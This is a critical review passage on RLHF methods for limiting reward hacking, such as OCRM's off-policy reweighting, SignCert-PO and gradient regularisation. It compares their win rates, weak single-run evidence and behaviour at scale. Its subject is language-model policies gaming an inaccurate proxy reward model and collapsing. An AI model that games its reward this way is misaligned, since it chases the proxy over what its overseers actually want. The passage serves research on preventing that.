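Instead of giving less weight to doubtful scores, a developer can update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this without collecting new labels. Its method, OCRM, returns to the original comparisons and gives more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight on a comparison is

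[π(y_w)·π(y_l)] / [π_ref(y_w)·π_ref(y_l)],

where π_ref is the policy that wrote the responses. With unlimited data, this gives the best reward model of the chosen form for the current policy's responses. With N comparisons and a largest possible weight of W, the limit on the extra loss includes a term proportional to W/√N.

That limit is of little use for text. If the current policy favours each of two 200-token responses by a factor of about 17,000, as in an earlier example, the weight on their comparison is about 300 million. The researchers therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02. They also average the two policies in the denominator. These changes keep training manageable, but they leave the weights close to equal, so the theorem no longer describes the method.

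OCRM also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty each time it retrains the reward model. An ablation with Pythia 1B suggests that this step accounts for much of the gain. All the figures come from single runs.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

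Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the retrained reward model, but the spread between seeds in the main experiment was about 2 points, so the evidence for the reweighting is weak. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain why moving the reference might help. They found that it leads training to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate, and that penalising large gradients has a similar effect.

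In the main experiment, OCRM raised the win rate for summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% with Pythia 1B, averaged over three seeds. With Pythia 6.9B, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The gains for short chatbot answers were only about 3 points.

Ono and colleagues combined OCRM with their own method, again using Pythia 1B. They describe OCRM as retraining on the policy's own responses, but OCRM reuses the original comparisons.

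| | Without OCRM | With OCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0% | 62.3% |

Each method alone prevents most of the collapse, leaving little for the other to prevent. The combination's 2.3-point gain over SignCert-PO comes from a single run and is about as large as the spread between seeds.

The two papers also report very different results for ordinary training. Both trained Pythia 1B on the same summarisation task with the same gold model. PPO finished at 62.9% in the OCRM paper, while Dr.GRPO finished at 21.0% in the SignCert-PO paper, where SignCert-PO reached 60.0%. The algorithms and settings differ, including a KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for Dr.GRPO, so these figures don't show that PPO is better than SignCert-PO. But they do show that SignCert-PO's large lead over Dr.GRPO, which collapsed, doesn't guarantee a lead over a stable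 baseline.

Retraining the reward model can also reduce stability. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* notes that a policy converges less easily when the reward model keeps changing. In OCRM, retraining after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining after every 25,000 or 50,000. The researchers suspect this is because the network PPO uses to predict rewards, which they reset each time, needs time to become accurate again. OCRM also needs the original preference data and the probabilities that the original policy gave to the responses in it, while SignCert-PO uses neither. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, and reports faster learning and better results on a separate test.

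### Larger models

SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO shrinks as the Pythia policies get larger. For summaries, it is 39.0 points at 1 billion parameters, 8.4 at 2.8 billion and 1.7 at 6.9 billion. The last figure comes from one run of each method, with SignCert-PO finishing at 89.0% and Dr.GRPO at 87.3%. If the evaluation used 512 prompts, as the smaller experiments did, the difference is about nine prompts.

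Ono and colleagues suggest that larger proxies stay accurate for longer and leave less to correct. Their measurements at 1 and 2.8 billion parameters support this, but the result at 6.9 billion is harder to reconcile with it. Because of memory limits, they trained that policy against a proxy with only 1 billion parameters, yet Dr.GRPO still did well. An inaccurate proxy may do less harm to a stronger starting policy, or the change of gold model may matter, since GPT-4.1 Nano gave higher win rates than Skywork to the same Pythia 1B policies.

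Other tests of robust reward modelling are just as small. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), for example, trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against a reward model with 44 million. Decugis and colleagues studied models with up to 35 billion parameters, but did not test weights based on reliability.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the SignCert-PO comparison or run it on a policy with more than 6.9 billion parameters. No AI laboratory appears to have reported using SignCert-PO, BSPO or AdvPO to train a model it has released, although a laboratory could use one of these methods without reporting it. The papers on SignCert-PO, OCRM and gradient regularisation share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.
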